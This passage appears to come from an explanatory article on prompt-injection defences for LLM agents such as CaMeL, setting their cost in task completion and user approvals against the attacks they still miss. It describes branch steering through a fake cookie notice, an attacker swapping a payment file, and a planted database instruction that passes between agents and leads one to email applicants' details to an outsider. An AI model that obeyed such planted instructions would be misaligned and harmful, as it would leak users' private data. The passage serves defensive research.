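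Garby and colleagues measured the cost of the policies separately, by running CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times each.

| Model | Tasks completed, policies off | Tasks completed, policies on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 37.5% |

These figures are imprecise because there were so few tasks, but the policies clearly prevented the agent from doing much of its work. They also weren't needed against most of the attacks, because in 97 of the 144 task-attack combinations the attacker needed an action that a plan for the user's task would never contain.

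Writing the plan in advance makes tasks harder to complete, even without policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on a benchmark of professional tasks in which one agent delegates work to four others. Using CaMeL without policies for each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drop was 13.4 points. A privileged model has to write code that extracts information from a tool's output before seeing any, and stronger models seem to be better at this. The researchers also had to add descriptions of each tool's output format, which ordinary agents don't need because they can work out the format from the output.

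Planning ability helps less if the right action depends on something the agent has yet to read. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 such tasks, in which the agent meets helpful instructions along the way, such as a checkout page that requires the user to log in. CaMeL completed none of them with any of the four models tested, while GPT-4o without a defence completed 53.3%. The researchers count only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as requiring such replanning, so AgentDojo scores greatly understate how much CaMeL reduces task completion in open-ended work. All four models were older, and newer models might prepare for more possibilities.

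*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) takes that preparation further with an agent that operates a computer through its screen. The planner can't see the screen, so it writes branches for events such as a cookie banner covering the page. An average plan had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans in AgentDojo. Around half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that never ran. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Its scores count a task as solved if any of a set number of attempts succeeds, so a user who gets one attempt may do worse.

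CaMeL is also slow. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes this to the time it takes to write a program, interpret it, rewrite it after errors and make extra calls to the quarantined model.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) objects that the usual comparison ignores the work of supervising an undefended agent. Real products often require the user's approval before acting. GitHub Copilot Chat, for example, uses read-only tools freely in Microsoft's code editor but needs approval for others. Letting an undefended agent do anything in a benchmark is equivalent to having a user approve every action.

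Labels can reduce the number of approvals, because an action needs approval only if it might break a policy. On AgentDojo, adding labels and policies to a simple agent reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without lowering task completion. Kolluri and colleagues then built an agent that takes the policies into account when planning. It reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES, an earlier system with labels. They assumed that users would approve every action that led to a completed task, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would notice a bad action.

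Their agent can also ask the user to endorse a whole email as trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. Bob's email asks for only one errand, so endorsing it saves Alice no work. Approving the outgoing message is safer because the approval covers only that invoice and that address.

### What stays exposed

CaMeL can't ensure that a summary is true, so the supplier's email could still mislead Alice through a false summary. Types don't prevent deception either, since a stranger's address and the accountant's are both valid email addresses.

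False values can also send a program down the wrong branch of a legitimate plan, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement. The plan included a step for dismissing such notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's website. Policies help little here because the action is only a click at certain coordinates, which could close a notice or open a malicious page. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and using another model to confirm the target, but they also devised attacks that targeted each check's weaknesses.

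Some harmful actions are what the user requested. Garby and colleagues let the planner approve certain uses of untrusted data in advance, because tasks such as paying a bill from a file are impossible otherwise. Attacks on their agent succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had told the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Blocking the use of the file stopped the attack but also stopped the agent from paying genuine bills from files.

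Asking the user for approval doesn't reliably solve this problem. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired people approve unsafe actions, and that even a careful reader could miss stolen information hidden in a message as invisible characters.

Agents that are secure separately can also be insecure together. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a group of three CaMeL agents to send a summary of job applicants' details to a colleague on Slack. A planted instruction in the applicant database reached the coordinating agent as data. That agent included the resulting summary in its request to the messaging agent, whose planner treated the whole request as coming from its user and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. This is a failure of parser equivalence, since one agent handled the text as data and the next treated it as an instruction.

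Their repair gives each request separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and zero with the repair. These fixed attacks were a weak test of the newest models, since none succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence. The repair's design is a stronger reason to trust it than these results, because untrusted text can no longer reach another agent's planner.

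Finally, someone has to write the policies, and the interpreter will enforce any mistakes in them. *The Same Zero* (2026) describes a gate that checked where an agent was sending things. Its list of fields to check included "recipient", "to" and "email", but AgentDojo's email tool used "recipients", "cc" and "bcc", so the gate didn't check them. A developer can fix that list once somebody notices the gap. A policy for Alice's invoices is harder to write, because whether the accountant should receive one may depend on an errand that Bob hasn't thought of yet. Her firm must either decide in advance who may receive each file or have the assistant ask her when the errand comes up.
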